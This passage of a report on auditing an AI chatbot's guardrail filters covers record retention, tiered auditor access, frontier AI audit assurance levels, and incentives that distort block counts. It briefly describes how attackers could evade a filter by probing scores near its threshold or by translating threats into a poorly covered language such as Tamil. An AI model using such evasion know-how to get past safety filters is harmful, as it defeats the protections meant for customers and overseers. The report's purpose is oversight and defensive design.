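The bank may also delete text before an auditor can check it. If it deletes text after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year can read only the last month's messages. The bank could instead set aside 3,000 random messages each month in restricted storage and delete them after the audit. Removing names from that sample would help, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research on de-anonymisation as a reason to worry even about data without names.

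### Who should see what

Records can reveal a filter's weak points as well as customers' secrets. An attacker could copy the wording of threats that got through, and use scores just below the threshold to work out how much to change a message. Even an error rate can help an attacker. If the bank published that its filter caught only 40% of threats in Tamil, someone could translate a threat into Tamil before sending it.

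The bank could therefore give different readers different access:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Public | Monthly totals and overall error rates |
| Filter vendor | Confirmed mistakes, with personal data replaced |
| Authority, after an incident | Records of that incident, with the filter's version and settings |
| Outside auditor | All decision records without text, plus the text of a sample the auditor chooses |
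| Bank's investigators | The text of a case, with the reason for access logged |

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of every event and can disclose events one at a time. An auditor could therefore choose 3,000 records from the full list, and the bank could decrypt only those. The auditor could read them on the bank's premises or on a monitored device.

Keeping weak points secret also has a drawback, because the bank's Tamil-speaking staff would want to know that the filter protects them less. A reasonable compromise would be to publish error rates by language after a fixed delay, such as 90 days. The bank would then have time to fix the problem but couldn't hide it indefinitely.

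### What auditing proposals ask companies to show

Proposals for auditing the most advanced AI developers call for much of this evidence, but they don't single out guardrail records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, each adding to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Examples of what the company provides |
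|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Access to several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off |
| 2 | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews |
| 3 | Years | Full access to all models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems, unannounced inspections |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

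Their list of evidence that companies may provide has no entry for guardrail decisions, though it includes system logs and monitoring dashboards, either of which could contain them. At level 1, an auditor can learn how well a filter performs in tests without learning how often it timed out on real traffic last month.

This omission matters because Brundage and colleagues warn that relaxing a filter's threshold or replacing its classifier can make an audit's conclusions outdated. Guardrail records that include the threshold and version would show when either changed, so they should have their own entry on the list.

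*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is similarly broad. It asks agent developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and rejected plans, among other things, and asks the companies that use agents to protect those logs and make tampering evident. Its list of what to log doesn't mention guardrail verdicts either.

### How incentives distort the reports

It isn't obvious what a good block count would be. A high count may make the bank's customers seem dangerous or its chatbot irritating, and a low one may make the bank seem lax. Staff can also raise or lower the count without making anyone safer.

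The bank could report fewer blocks by counting conversations instead of messages, or by instructing the model to decline threats in its own words so that a filter on its answers has less to block. It could report more by lowering the threshold, which would mostly add harmless messages, or by including staff tests in the total. Each of these figures could be accurate under the bank's own counting rule, so the bank and the auditor should agree on the rule before the reporting period begins.

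Error rates are harder to manipulate than counts if the report includes both missed violations and wrongly blocked messages, because lowering the blocking threshold to catch more violations usually means wrongly blocking more messages. The auditor should choose the test messages and keep them private. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors define their own measures.

The bank also has an incentive to lose records if it has to report the 1,400 timeouts but not the 200 requests it can't explain. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Zhao is more cautious about lost records, because a missing record doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. To respect both points, the report could list the 200 requests as unchecked without calling them violations.

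Even a company that measures its misses carefully may not publish them. Pinterest has estimated violations daily for more than a year, but Dobi and colleagues report only relative results because the actual rates for sensitive policies are confidential. The first bank to publish how many threats its filters miss would probably look worse than competitors that publish nothing, so a requirement to publish would work better if it applied to all banks at once.
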